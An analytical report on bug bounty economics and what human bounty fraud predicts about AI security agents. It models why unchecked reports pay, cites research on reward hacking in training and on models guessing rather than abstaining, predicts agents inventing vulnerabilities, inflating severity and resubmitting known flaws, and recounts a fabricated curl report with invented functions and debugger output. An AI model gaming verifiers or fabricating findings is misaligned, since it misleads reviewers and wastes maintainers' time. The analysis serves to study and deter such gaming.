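# What human bug bounty fraud predicts about AI agents gaming vulnerability rewards

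## How bug bounties work and how AI agents are rewarded for finding flaws

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for reports of security flaws. An organisation publishes its rules, researchers who accept them probe its software, and the organisation pays only for valid reports. People usually credit the idea to Netscape, the browser company, which launched a rewards programme in 1995, according to Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015). Google and other large technology companies run their own programmes. Many smaller firms go through platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, which recruit researchers and handle reports and payments.

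Some bug reporters are now AI security agents, which are language models that use tools to search software for flaws and report them. Bounty programmes have years of experience with people who wanted the reward without doing the work. That experience may help predict what agents will do when a reward depends on finding flaws.

### One report, from discovery to payment

A typical case might begin when a researcher notices that an online shop's search page runs any script typed into the search box. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, lets an attacker run code in another customer's browser. She reads the programme's brief, a kind of contract that sets out which sites are in scope and how much the programme pays for each type of flaw. Then she writes up the steps to reproduce the problem and attaches a proof of concept, a script or input meant to show that an attacker can trigger the flaw.

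Her report goes to triage, where the programme decides whether the flaw is real, new and in scope, and how serious it is. On HackerOne, the platform's staff may review the report first, followed by the customer's security team. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's handbook page for this work, tells engineers to check the platform's validation instead of relying on it. They have a separate test area for reproducing flaws. They close duplicates, compare the report with the scope, and score valid reports on CVSS, a common severity scale from 0 to 10. They mark a report "triaged" only after these steps. The label means that the flaw is live and awaits a fix.

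The size of a bounty usually depends on severity, a rating of how much harm the flaw could do. Under the tables that Google introduced in July 2024, a cross-site scripting flaw like the one above could earn $20,000 on its most sensitive domains and $200 on a low-priority acquisition. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces those tables and explains that Google's reviewers decide the final sum, with bonuses and penalties for things like the quality of the report. Only the first person to submit a valid report of a flaw gets paid, and *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models the arrangement as a winner-take-all race.

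Most reports end some other way. The table below uses the definitions in HackerOne's *Report States* and Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons*, and shows how many points each outcome adds to or takes from a reporter's standing on HackerOne.

| Outcome | Meaning | HackerOne points |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (resolved) | The flaw was real and the programme has fixed it | +7 |
| Duplicate | Someone had already reported the flaw, or the programme already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report |
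| Informative | The information is correct but calls for no action | 0 |
| Out of scope | The programme's policy excludes this asset or type of flaw | Often closed as informative, so 0 |
| Not applicable | Nobody can reproduce the problem, or it has no security effect | −5 |
| Spam | The report is irrelevant, incomprehensible, abusive or machine-made noise | −10 |

In *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016), the term "invalid report" covers spam, out-of-scope reports, and reports of issues that do not exist or have no security impact. The boundaries are not strict in practice. Intigriti warns its customers against labeling wrong reports "informative" to be kind, so some of the counts that follow probably depend on how willing reviewers were to call a report invalid.

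### How often reports fail, and why

Between January 2013 and June 2015, Bugcrowd's customers received 37,227 submissions and paid for 3,621 of them (9.7%). In public programmes, 34.5% of submissions were invalid, 18% were valid, and most of the rest were duplicates. In invitation-only programmes, which admitted only researchers with an acceptance rate of at least 50%, 26.3% were invalid and 36.1% were valid.

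The 34.5% invalid rate is uncertain. eWEEK's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds* gives the platform's running totals, which show 14,857 invalid submissions out of 32,437, or 46%, by the end of March 2015. The two figures cover nearly the same period, so the gap probably reflects how reports were classified rather than a large difference in their quality. The 2015 report put about 8% of public submissions in a fourth category, "ignored", while the running totals have only three categories. Counting the ignored reports as invalid would close much of the gap, but not all of it. The Bugcrowd figures therefore support only a rough estimate that between a third and a half of submissions were invalid.

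Google's data show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, had access to the company's internal records for 2023 and 2024. They write that most reports lead to no product bug, the ticket that reviewers open with the team responsible for the software, but they give no percentage. Google states on an undated page of its programme rules that roughly 90% of submissions have little or no practical significance for security. The vast majority of first-time reporters never find a product bug.

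The same records show how strongly researchers respond to higher rewards. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its top rewards. Over the next six months, reports that reviewers singled out for exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the total number of vulnerabilities rose by only 37%. The evidence that the higher rewards caused the change is strongest for the most sensitive domains, where rewards had gone up most. Better reports are what a bounty programme is meant to produce, but the dataset contains only confirmed vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether larger rewards also drew more bad reports. The number of newcomers stayed about level, which is at least mild evidence against a flood of bad reports.

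HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid and exploitable, according to company figures cited in The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*. A decade earlier, 21% of submissions across all of Bugcrowd's programmes were valid. The two platforms define validity differently, but if the figures are even roughly comparable, the share of valid submissions has barely changed while the number of submissions has risen sharply. At the software company Elastic, a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, and Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* counts more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. Reading them all would take people roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Google had frozen its bounty programme for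 open-source software amid complaints about poorly researched AI reports.

For *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public, of which 1,400 were invalid. Programmes choose what to publish, so this 14% doesn't show how often reports are rejected overall. The paper sorts the reasons for rejection for the most common type of flaw in the collection, information disclosure. Some rejected reports described problems that nobody could reproduce. More of the categories cover reports in which someone saw something real but misread it: a version number that was already public, a test password mistaken for a live one, a file that anyone was supposed to be able to open, or a feature working as designed. The paper doesn't count the reports in each category, but Elastic's experience is consistent with this pattern. Its software is open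 source, and reports that "disclose" its source code or version numbers account for a significant share of its rejections.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent either. Among 259 pairs of closely similar reports with different verdicts, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict in 60% of cases, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. Zheng and colleagues read this as leniency towards established reporters. Their main example is weaker evidence than the statistic, because the two nearly identical reports, one accepted and one rejected, concerned different websites. The reviewers had a decent reason to reject the second report, since an attacker could not have used the flaw on that site to change anything sensitive.

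### Where an agent's reward comes from

When an agent finds a flaw, the bounty goes to its operator, the person or company that runs it. The best-documented case is XBOW, a start-up whose agent reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking in 2025. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the agent searched for flaws on its own, automated "validators" tested each finding, and a human security team reviewed everything before submission, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required. For a suspected cross-site scripting flaw, for example, a validator opened the page in a browser and checked that the injected script had run.

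Of nearly 1,060 reports, programmes had resolved 130 and triaged 303. Another 208 were duplicates, 209 informative and 36 not applicable, and the rest had no verdict yet. The post states that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real and actionable issue, but its own figures contradict this. Counting resolved and triaged reports as successes, 433 of the 886 reports with a verdict succeeded, or 49%. SecurityBrief US gives the same success rate for all the autonomous agents on HackerOne in 2025, which submitted more than 560 valid reports by HackerOne's count. XBOW's reports probably make up a good part of that total, so the matching rate is hardly independent confirmation.

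XBOW presumably earned some bounty money, but its first place was in reputation points, not earnings, as *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* points out. The ranking was valuable even apart from the money, because XBOW sells security testing. The programmes learned of several hundred real flaws to fix, but they also had to spend hours on the reports that failed.

Training rewards a model with scores instead of money. The model produces a finding, and a verifier, the person, model or program that determines whether a finding earns a reward, scores it. The training process then adjusts the model to make whatever led to a high score more likely. The model gets better at finding bugs if high scores go to real vulnerabilities, but if the verifier has a blind spot, training can just as easily teach the model to exploit it, and the developer may not notice until someone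 uses the model on real software.

In other settings, findings are merely counted. Developers run an agent on a benchmark with a fixed set of targets and publish the number it broke into. XBOW started this way, with practice challenges from security-training companies and then with its own benchmark. Scanning companies give customers a list of suspected flaws, which helps justify their fee. The developer faces no penalty for a false finding unless somebody checks. False findings inflate benchmark scores, and in scans they create work for the customer's engineers.

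These settings overlap. XBOW used its HackerOne campaign to collect records of its agent's work for reinforcing its models, and XBOW (2025) describes the platform as an immediate feedback loop for improving accuracy. The company doesn't explain how the records entered training. But if an operator trains a model on bounty verdicts, a reviewer who wrongly accepts a report also rewards the model for producing it.

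### Fraud, honest error and reward gaming

Reward gaming means getting a reward for a vulnerability without delivering what the reward was meant for, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Fraud is reward gaming with intent to deceive. For example, a reporter commits fraud by claiming a bounty with a screenshot doctored to show a break-in that never happened.

Google's *Verify the output of the tools* describes a case that looks more like honest error. A researcher reported a database flaw in a YouTube page supposedly written in PHP, a web programming language, but YouTube does not use PHP and the page did not exist. A scanning tool had apparently mistakenly reported a flaw because its own test string came back in the page's code. The researcher explained the flaw's implications at length without ever visiting the page.

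Bugcrowd's most prolific submitter may be an example of gaming without proven deceit. He sent 1,094 reports in under a year and a half, and programmes accepted 4% of them, or about 44. The valid ones earned him an average of $20.54 each. He also collected 120 entries in programmes' halls of fame, so some programmes may have set a lower bar for recognition than for acceptance. Bugcrowd suspected that he cared more about being known for his submission count than about the money. He may have believed in every report, but the effect on the people who had to read them was the same either way.

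The text of a false report seldom shows whether the reporter was dishonest or mistaken. One submission collected by Zheng and colleagues claimed a critical flaw using a demonstration that someone else had already published, and the programme closed it as spam. The sender could have been a swindler, or a beginner who had followed a tutorial and mistaken the result for a discovery. The platform's categories don't help, since they record what was wrong with the claim but not what the reporter believed. Sending unchecked scanner output falls between fraud and honest error. The sender knows that many of the reports will be false but not which ones, and in the economic model of Laszka and colleagues, time spent checking them brings in no extra money.

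Language models make a report's text even less useful as evidence. HackerOne's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* notes that vulnerabilities invented by a model can be hard to tell from genuine ones. Better evidence comes from the reporter's other submissions or, for an agent, from the log of what it ran and the results. If the log shows a failed test and the report describes a success, the agent has done more than misread the result. The programme usually doesn't have that log, which the operator holds. HackerOne has responded by making intent matter less. Under the rules described in its *Navigating the AI Wave*, whoever submits a report is responsible for its quality, whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft.

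### Turning the human record into predictions

The rest of this report uses patterns in how people have exploited bounty programmes to make predictions about AI security agents, then checks those predictions against studies and incidents involving agents. Each prediction has to be specific enough that this evidence could contradict it.

Of XBOW's decided reports, 28% were marked informative or not applicable, compared with the 34.5% of reports judged invalid from people who joined Bugcrowd's public programmes. A prediction that an agent's reports will be rejected at least as often as those people's therefore fails, but the margin is modest, the categories match only roughly, and validators and human reviewers checked the agent's findings. XBOW's share is close to the 26.3% for Bugcrowd's invitation-only researchers, who had also been screened. A better prediction would concern agents whose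 findings are submitted without screening.

People cheat bounty programmes for money and status, and an AI agent may want neither. This difference would undermine any prediction based on greed, but it does much less to weaken predictions based on how reports are verified. If reviewers reward reports that merely look right, such reports will multiply, whether the reward is money for a person or a training score for an agent. The predictions worth making are therefore the ones based on verification. Where agents depart from the human pattern, the difference in motive is one of the first explanations to consider.

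The cleanest evidence about human bug bounty researchers comes from before 2025. Wang and colleagues stopped their main analysis at December 2024 partly because AI tools for finding and reporting bugs spread so quickly the following year. SecurityBrief US reports that 70% of researchers in HackerOne's own survey use AI tools in their work. A badly researched report submitted under a person's name in 2026 may therefore contain a model's reasoning.

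The test is also partly retrospective. Much of the evidence about agents from 2025 and 2026 was public before anyone wrote these predictions down, and people who already know how agents behave can easily find similar behavior in the human record. A correct prediction therefore deserves less credit than a real forecast would. Failed predictions are harder to explain away, because hindsight should have prevented them.

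## Why unchecked reports pay: an economic model for people and agents

A reporter who suspects a flaw can check that it is real or send the report straight away and leave the checking to the programme. Laszka and colleagues published the first formal model of this choice in 2016, years before language models could write passable bug reports. The model requires only that a reporter's behaviour shift towards whatever is rewarded more, which is roughly true of both bounty hunters and language models in training.

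### The 2016 model

A reporter spends time t searching and finds D(t) candidates, or possible vulnerabilities. More searching produces more candidates, with diminishing returns. A fixed share Φ of the candidates are real. The reporter can then spend time v checking, which determines whether each of I(v) candidates is real. Checking also has diminishing returns, because a sensible reporter checks the easiest candidates first.

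The reporter drops the candidates that a check has shown to be false and submits the rest, including unchecked ones. The number of valid reports is therefore Φ × D(t), regardless of how much the reporter checks. The number of invalid reports is (1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v)).

If the programme pays an average bounty b for each valid report, and the reporter's time is worth W an hour, the reporter gains

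b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

The organisation gets a value V from each valid report and pays the bounty. It also bears a cost C for processing every report, good or bad:

(V − b) × Φ × D(t) − C × [Φ × D(t) + (1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v))]

Proposition 1 in the paper is that, without any rule against invalid reports, the best amount of checking for the reporter is zero. Checking time v appears in the reporter's formula only once, as a cost. A check can't make a false candidate real or raise the payment for a real one. It only removes invalid reports, which cost the reporter nothing. The organisation benefits from checking because each false candidate the reporter drops saves it C, but it doesn't pay the reporter to check.

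The other half of the proposition is that the reporter searches until the expected bounties from one more hour would only just cover the cost of that hour. This happens when D′(t), the rate of new candidates per hour, falls to W/(b × Φ). A bigger bounty therefore leads to more searching, and to more valid and invalid reports in the same proportion as before. In the paper's numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 to the organisation, processing any report costs 1, and Φ is 0.2. Each valid report then arrives with four invalid ones, so the organisation spends 5 on processing for every real flaw. That leaves at most 5 for the bounty before the organisation loses money. The best bounty is 2.07.

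Many people do check their findings, so the proposition can't fully explain how people behave. Pride and reputation probably explain some of the checking, and the effort of writing a report, discussed below, explains some more.

### Three ways to make a reporter check

Laszka and colleagues analyse three rules that an organisation could use, and HackerOne runs real versions of the first two.

The first is an accuracy threshold. The programme accepts reports only from people whose valid reports make up at least a share α of everything they send. A reporter who wants to earn as much as possible will do the minimum, which means checking this fraction of the candidates:

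(α − Φ) / (α × (1 − Φ))

Suppose a reporter has 100 candidates, Φ is 0.2 and the bounty is $500. With no rule, the reporter submits all 100, and the programme pays $10,000 for 20 real flaws and has to read 80 invalid reports. Under an accuracy threshold of 0.5, the reporter must check 75 candidates. On average, the reporter finds that 15 of those are real and submits them, and drops the 60 false ones. The reporter submits the other 25 unchecked, of which 5 are real and 20 are false. The programme now receives 40 reports, half of them valid, and pays the same $10,000.

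Raising accuracy from 20% to 50% takes 75 checks, while raising it from 50% to 80% takes only 19 more. If each check costs a person $20, meeting the 0.5 threshold costs $1,500, or 15% of the bounties. If each check by an agent costs $0.50, its operator pays $37.50. Proposition 1 still applies to both, since each would earn more by not checking at all, but the agent's operator gives up very little by checking.

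Both prices are illustrative, and the true ones vary a lot by type of flaw. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours to validate a report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Each check would then cost $50 to $500, so $20 is low for a person. The agent's 50 cents may also be too low for hard cases. The same paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on model use, on the order of $10 an attempt, for several hundred attempts to build working attacks on the Firefox browser, which produced two crude successes. But building an attack is harder than confirming a flaw. XBOW's validators opened a page in a browser to see whether a script ran, which presumably costs far less.

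Under the same assumptions, skipping checks saves the agent's operator much less than it costs the programme. If a programme spends $50 to $500 on each invalid report, the 80 in the example cost it $4,000 to $40,000. The operator could have prevented all of that by spending $50 on checks.

A Φ of 0.2 is plausible for an agent. In early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox produced by Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla accepted 22 (19.6%) as vulnerabilities. Anthropic had presumably discarded the weakest candidates first, so the share of vulnerabilities among all candidates was probably lower.

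A constant price per check is also simpler than the paper's assumption, which is that the easy candidates come first and each further check takes longer. With the checking function in the paper's numerical example, I(v) = ln(20v + 1), each additional check takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The last few checks needed to meet a strict threshold would then cost the most, and the $1,500 and $37.50 above could be well off. The model also assumes that checks are always correct, which matters more for agents, whose checks can be wrong.

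The second rule caps the number of reports. With a cap of 40, the reporter in the example could again check 75 candidates and send 40 reports, half of them valid. The reporter could also stop searching at 40 candidates and send them all unchecked, which would give the programme 8 valid reports and 32 invalid ones. Which choice pays better depends on how much searching and checking cost.

The third rule, which Laszka and colleagues proposed themselves, is a validation reward. In the version they study, the organisation pays a higher bounty but deducts an amount δ for each invalid report. Checking a candidate saves the reporter δ if it is false, so a check is worth doing if it costs less than (1 − Φ) × δ. With Φ at 0.2, a person whose checks cost $20 starts checking once δ passes $25, and an agent whose checks cost 50 cents starts once δ passes 63 cents.

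In the paper's simulations, when all hackers were alike, the accuracy threshold raised the organisation's gain by up to 70%, the validation reward by 69% and the cap by 55%. When the simulation included a second type of hacker who was worse at checking, the validation reward still added 52%, but the accuracy threshold added 31% and the cap only 13%. The validation reward's deduction lets each hacker check as much as is worthwhile for them, whereas a threshold pushes everyone towards the same standard. A badly chosen cap left the organisation worse off than having no rule.

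People and agents differ in checking cost far more than the two types in that simulation do. Meeting an accuracy threshold of 0.5 costs the person in the example 40 times as much as it costs the agent. If the bounty were $50 instead of $500, the person would spend $1,500 on checks to earn $1,000 and would quit, while the agent would carry on. A rule meant to stop machine-made reports could therefore drive out people first.

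*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models the harm from losing those people. It extends Gal-Or and colleagues' model of the race between researchers and attackers by adding a participation cost that falls only on researchers, since attackers never file reports. In the main example, this cost shrinks the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Attackers then reach more of the severe flaws first, and the organisation comes out ahead only if reading reports was expensive enough to begin with. As Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, the model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main problem that anti-spam rules are meant to solve. It is better read as an estimate of the harm such rules do than as a judgement of whether they are worthwhile.

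### What changes when reviewers make mistakes

In the 2016 model, programmes never pay for an invalid report, and sending one is free. Neither is quite true. The extension in this part is this reference's own and does not come from the cited papers. It adds three quantities:

- c is the cost of writing up and sending one report.
- k is what a rejection costs the reporter. It could be a lost deposit, or the value of lost reputation points.
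- q is the probability that the programme pays for a report that is in fact invalid.

Sending an unchecked candidate is better than staying silent when

[Φ + (1 − Φ) × q] × b > c + (1 − Φ) × (1 − q) × k

The left side is the expected payment, either for a real flaw or for a false one that passes review. The right side is the cost of the report plus the expected penalty. Φ is the probability that the particular candidate is real.

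Suppose the bounty is $500 and reviewers never err, so q is 0. With no penalty, a person whose time writing a report is worth $40 should send anything with at least an 8% chance of being real. For an agent that writes the report for 50 cents, the break-even is 0.1%, so its operator would profit from hunches that are wrong 998 times in 1,000. A penalty of $20 raises the person's break-even to 11.5% and the agent's to 3.9%. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the agent's new break-even because writing the report costs so little.

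A reporter can also check first. If a check costs h, it beats sending the candidate unchecked when

h < (1 − Φ) × [c + (1 − q) × k − q × b]

This follows from subtracting one expected gain from the other. A reporter who checks a false candidate avoids the work of writing it up and the likely penalty, but gives up the chance of being paid by mistake.

In the earlier example, Φ = 0.2, a check costs the person $20 and the agent $0.50, there is no penalty, and reviewers are perfect. The person should check, because checking saves an average of $32 in wasted writing. The agent should not, because checking saves it only $0.40. So Proposition 1 holds for someone who can produce reports for almost nothing, but not for someone who has to write each one by hand. This may be the most important difference between the agent and the person. The work of writing a convincing report used to act as an unofficial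 penalty on false ones. People who pasted in raw scanner output already avoided that work, but language models let anyone avoid it and still submit a report that looks careful.

Because the agent gains so little by not checking, a penalty of 13 cents would be enough to make it check. But that result depends heavily on reviewers not paying for false reports, as shown in the table, which gives the smallest penalty that makes checking worthwhile at a bounty of $500.

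| Chance that the programme pays for a false report (q) | Penalty needed for the person | Penalty needed for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | $0.13 |
| 1% | None | $5.18 |
| 5% | $10.53 | $26.45 |
| 20% | $106.25 | $125.16 |

At an error rate of 1%, the penalty needed for the agent is already 40 times as high as with perfect reviewers. At 20%, the person and the agent need similar penalties, because the chance of being paid $500 by mistake is worth far more than what either spends on writing and checking.

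If the sender knows a report is false, Φ is zero, and sending it is profitable when q exceeds (c + k)/(b + k). With no penalty, the person profits if programmes pay for more than 8% of false reports, and the agent's operator profits if they pay for more than 0.1%. With a penalty of $20, the figures are 11.5% and 3.9%, the same as the break-even values of Φ above. These values match because the sender considers only the probability of payment, not whether it is deserved.

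Schechter suggested in 2002 that testers should pay the cost of processing their own reports, which amounts to a large k. Laszka and colleagues objected that this would keep many hackers from submitting anything. That objection was reasonable when nearly every reporter was a person for whom checking was slow and costly, but it is weaker for an operator who can check 100 candidates for $50. However, a flat charge would apply equally to both, and honest people also get reports rejected.

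The extension leaves out time as well. While a reporter checks a candidate, a rival may claim the bounty. If this happens 5% of the time, the delay costs an average of $5 per candidate in the example above, ten times the 50 cents the agent spends on the check. In a crowded programme, then, checking may not pay even when the check itself is cheap. The extension also treats q as fixed, although a reporter can often raise it with a more convincing report.

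### From bounties to training scores

The terms carry over to training and benchmarks fairly directly.

| Term | In a bounty programme | In training or on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| b | Bounty for an accepted report | Score for an accepted finding |
| c | Time or computing cost of writing a report | Often nothing |
| k | Lost deposit or reputation | Points deducted for a rejected finding |
| q | Chance that a reviewer pays for a false report | Chance that the verifier accepts a false finding |
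| h | Time or money spent on a check | Steps taken from a limited budget |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about question-answering. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model maximizes its expected score by never saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded answers simply as right or wrong. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than t confident. Deducting 1 point sets this threshold at 50%, and deducting 9 points sets it at 90%. The extension above gives the same rule when b is 1 and both c and q are zero.

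Some training schemes for finding vulnerabilities already include a penalty. In *VULPO* (2025), a model loses a point if it flags code whose flaw has already been fixed or misses a flaw in vulnerable code. Bounty programmes have no equivalent of the second penalty, which discourages the model from staying silent. If correct verdicts on fixed and vulnerable code earn the same reward, the model maximises its expected score by flagging any code it rates as more likely than not to be vulnerable.

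Unlike a human bounty hunter, an agent in training has no money or account to lose. But a deduction from its reward still changes which behaviour training reinforces, and there is some evidence that this is enough to reduce cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies a training task with a loophole that lets a model collect the reward without solving the problem. Deducting points for detected cheating reduced it, and the effect carried over to coding problems outside the training task. As the penalty rose, the rate of cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another. However large the penalty, though, a verifier that accepts a false finding rewards it in full, so q matters as much here as it does for bounties.

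Telling a model about a penalty after training works much less well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put penalties of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer into the prompt. The ten models they report on, among them GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty was 100 points. The models' stated confidence provided part of the information they needed to decide when to decline. When the researchers applied the correct cut-off to that confidence themselves, GPT-5-mini's average score on a very hard exam rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a normalised scale.

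Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that telling small open models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. Larger models may do better. Moon describes a case study from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, where four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At the two highest thresholds, however, they still scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time.

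All of this evidence concerns exam questions, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently. Still, it suggests that the rational reporter in the economic model should be the operator for bounties and the optimisation process in training, rather than the agent itself. The operator can read the programme's rules and build a filter that holds back doubtful findings. The optimisation process may be better than any person at finding a rare blind spot in a verifier because it makes so many attempts.

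The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, shows operators responding to an accuracy rule. In the 2025 final, seven automated systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that a low share of correct submissions reduced a team's score on each challenge. A system that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Even so, most systems were right more than 80% of the time when they submitted an input meant to trigger a flaw. They could easily check an input before submitting it by running it to see whether the program crashed. As the extension predicts, a small penalty was enough, though the designers' professional pride could also explain the result.

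Two teams did much worse, especially on repairs, where fewer than a third of their submissions were correct. Both had let their systems submit some repairs for suspected flaws that they had never triggered, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy mainly to bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. The penalty dropped one of the two teams, Theori, from second place to third.

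Agents won't necessarily flood programmes with worthless reports, because easy checking means honest reporting takes less effort too. Whether an agent's reports are better or worse than a person's should depend on whether rejection is penalised and how often the verifier is wrong, so the predictions below are conditional on both.

### Four predictions

1. Volume. When rejection costs nothing and nobody screens an agent's findings, more than half of its reports will be invalid. Between a third and a half of the submissions in Bugcrowd's early figures were invalid, so an unscreened agent that stayed within that range would count against the prediction. Where verifiers rarely make mistakes, even a small penalty should bring the invalid share down sharply. If it doesn't, the economic explanation is probably wrong, even if the flood of reports is real.

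2. Invention. Agents will report vulnerabilities that don't exist, and the kind of invention will depend on what the verifier fails to check. A reviewer who only reads will get persuasive text. A program that only confirms that a proof of concept produced the expected output will get proofs of concept that produce it without any vulnerability. This follows from the role of q, since a false report earns something only where it has a chance of passing. The prediction fails if false findings are just as common, and of the same kind, when the verifier is hard to fool. It would also fail if agents almost never invented findings, even for a verifier that accepts them readily.

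3. Inflation. Agents will overstate the severity of real flaws more often than they understate it wherever the reward rises with severity. Suppose a flaw deserves $500 and the reporter claims it is worth $5,000. If a reviewer accepts the higher rating one time in ten, the claim adds $450 to the expected payment. If a reviewer who disagrees merely lowers the rating, the reporter loses nothing by trying. An accuracy threshold doesn't help either, because the report still counts as valid. Inflation should therefore outlast rules that suppress invented flaws. Ratings that err equally in both directions would refute the prediction, since they would point to poor judgement instead of incentives. If agents inflate severity even when it has no effect on their score, they may simply be imitating human reports.

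4. Duplication. An agent that can look up a known flaw will submit it as a discovery if the verifier tests only whether the flaw is real. Looking up a flaw costs far less than finding one, and the candidate is almost certain to be genuine. The prediction fails if agents with access to old reports or published fixes seldom use them in this way, or use them just as often when the verifier checks for novelty. A simpler prediction, that agents will send more duplicates than people, already looks doubtful. Duplicates made up 23% of XBOW's decided reports, against roughly 40% of submissions to Bugcrowd's public programmes. In the AI Cyber Challenge a correct duplicate carried no accuracy penalty, yet all seven teams built filters to remove duplicates. One system did produce more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, but it had crashed, so the pile of duplicates was an accident and not a strategy.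 Nor is it clear that suppressing duplicates always helps the organisation. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a later model in which hackers may attack a company instead of reporting to it, finds cases where a policy that reduces duplicates leaves the company worse off.

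## Invented vulnerabilities and reviewers who only read the report

Well-documented cases of forged evidence from before language models are hard to find, but programmes publish few of the reports they reject, so forgery may have been more common than it looks. One of the better records comes from curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In January 2024 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that curl's bounty had received 415 reports in its first years. Of these, 64 described confirmed security problems, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and the remaining 66% were neither. Some came from "luck seekers", who searched the code for suspicious patterns or ran a simple scanner and submitted whatever they found. Their reports were wrong, but reviewers could usually see that at once.

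The first two invented reports Stenberg describes arrived in late 2023. One claimed that details of a serious flaw had leaked online the day before curl planned to announce it. The sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and curl closed the report quickly. The other described a memory error in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. It was in good English and proposed a fix, and the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the error. He asked several questions, got more invented claims in reply, and closed the report that afternoon.

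### The curl report of May 2025

On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne account submitted report 3125832, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), to curl. HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, carries many streams of data over one connection. According to the report, a malicious server could send curl data that made stream 3 depend on stream 7 and stream 7 depend on stream 3. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory, crash the program and perhaps let the attacker run code.

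The report contained a patch that would turn an existing Python library into the malicious server, along with scripts to run the attack. It also included output from a debugger, a tool for looking inside a running program, and a rule for detecting the attack on a network. The patch labeled the version of the file it modified "1a2b3c4", which looks more like a placeholder than a real identifier.

The patch did not work on current versions of the library. Purdy (2025) reports in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities* that when curl's reviewers asked about this, the account gave an unrequested explanation of cyclic dependencies and basic instructions for applying patches. It never sent a corrected patch. The report also named functions that did not exist in the libraries. Harry Sintonen, the security researcher who drew attention to the case, says the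 account responded to challenges by pointing to older or newer versions of the components and citing code changes that did not exist.

Sintonen also linked to the account's public activity on HackerOne as evidence that other organisations pay for such reports. Gooding (2025), in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports*, repeats the claim. Neither identifies a false report that earned a bounty, so the earlier payments may have been for real flaws.

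Sintonen's explanation is that paying the bounty costs less than hiring an expert to analyse the report. This is plausible. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for expert validation, a review would cost between $150 and $3,000. curl's bounty for a low-severity flaw was $500. An organisation that considered only the current report could therefore save money by paying, but doing so would raise q, the chance of payment for a false report, for everyone who submitted one afterwards.

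Accounts differ on how the report ended. Gooding writes that the reporter closed it as "not applicable", which doesn't lower a reporter's reputation when the reporter does it. Purdy writes that curl's developers closed it. curl still made the report public, but the record shows only the status, not who chose it. If Gooding is right, the reporter avoided the five-point loss that curl could have imposed with the same status. The reporter also avoided the larger penalty for spam, which is how HackerOne told Purdy it treats hallucinated vulnerabilities. Avoiding a penalty is the obvious motive, but it is still a guess. In the economic model above, a reporter who can withdraw as soon as the questions get difficult faces a k of zero, and may still get paid by a less careful programme.

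### Why the fabrication was convincing

Stenberg went through the false claims in this report in a talk in February 2026, which Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Open source security in spite of AI*. He admitted that he had wasted far too much time on the report. His slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), list the same lies: a function that does not exist, a made-up debugger session, a crash that does not happen, and invented contents for the registers, the small stores where a processor keeps the values it is working on. Stenberg does not explain in the slides why such inventions convince people, but the way reviewers work suggests some reasons.

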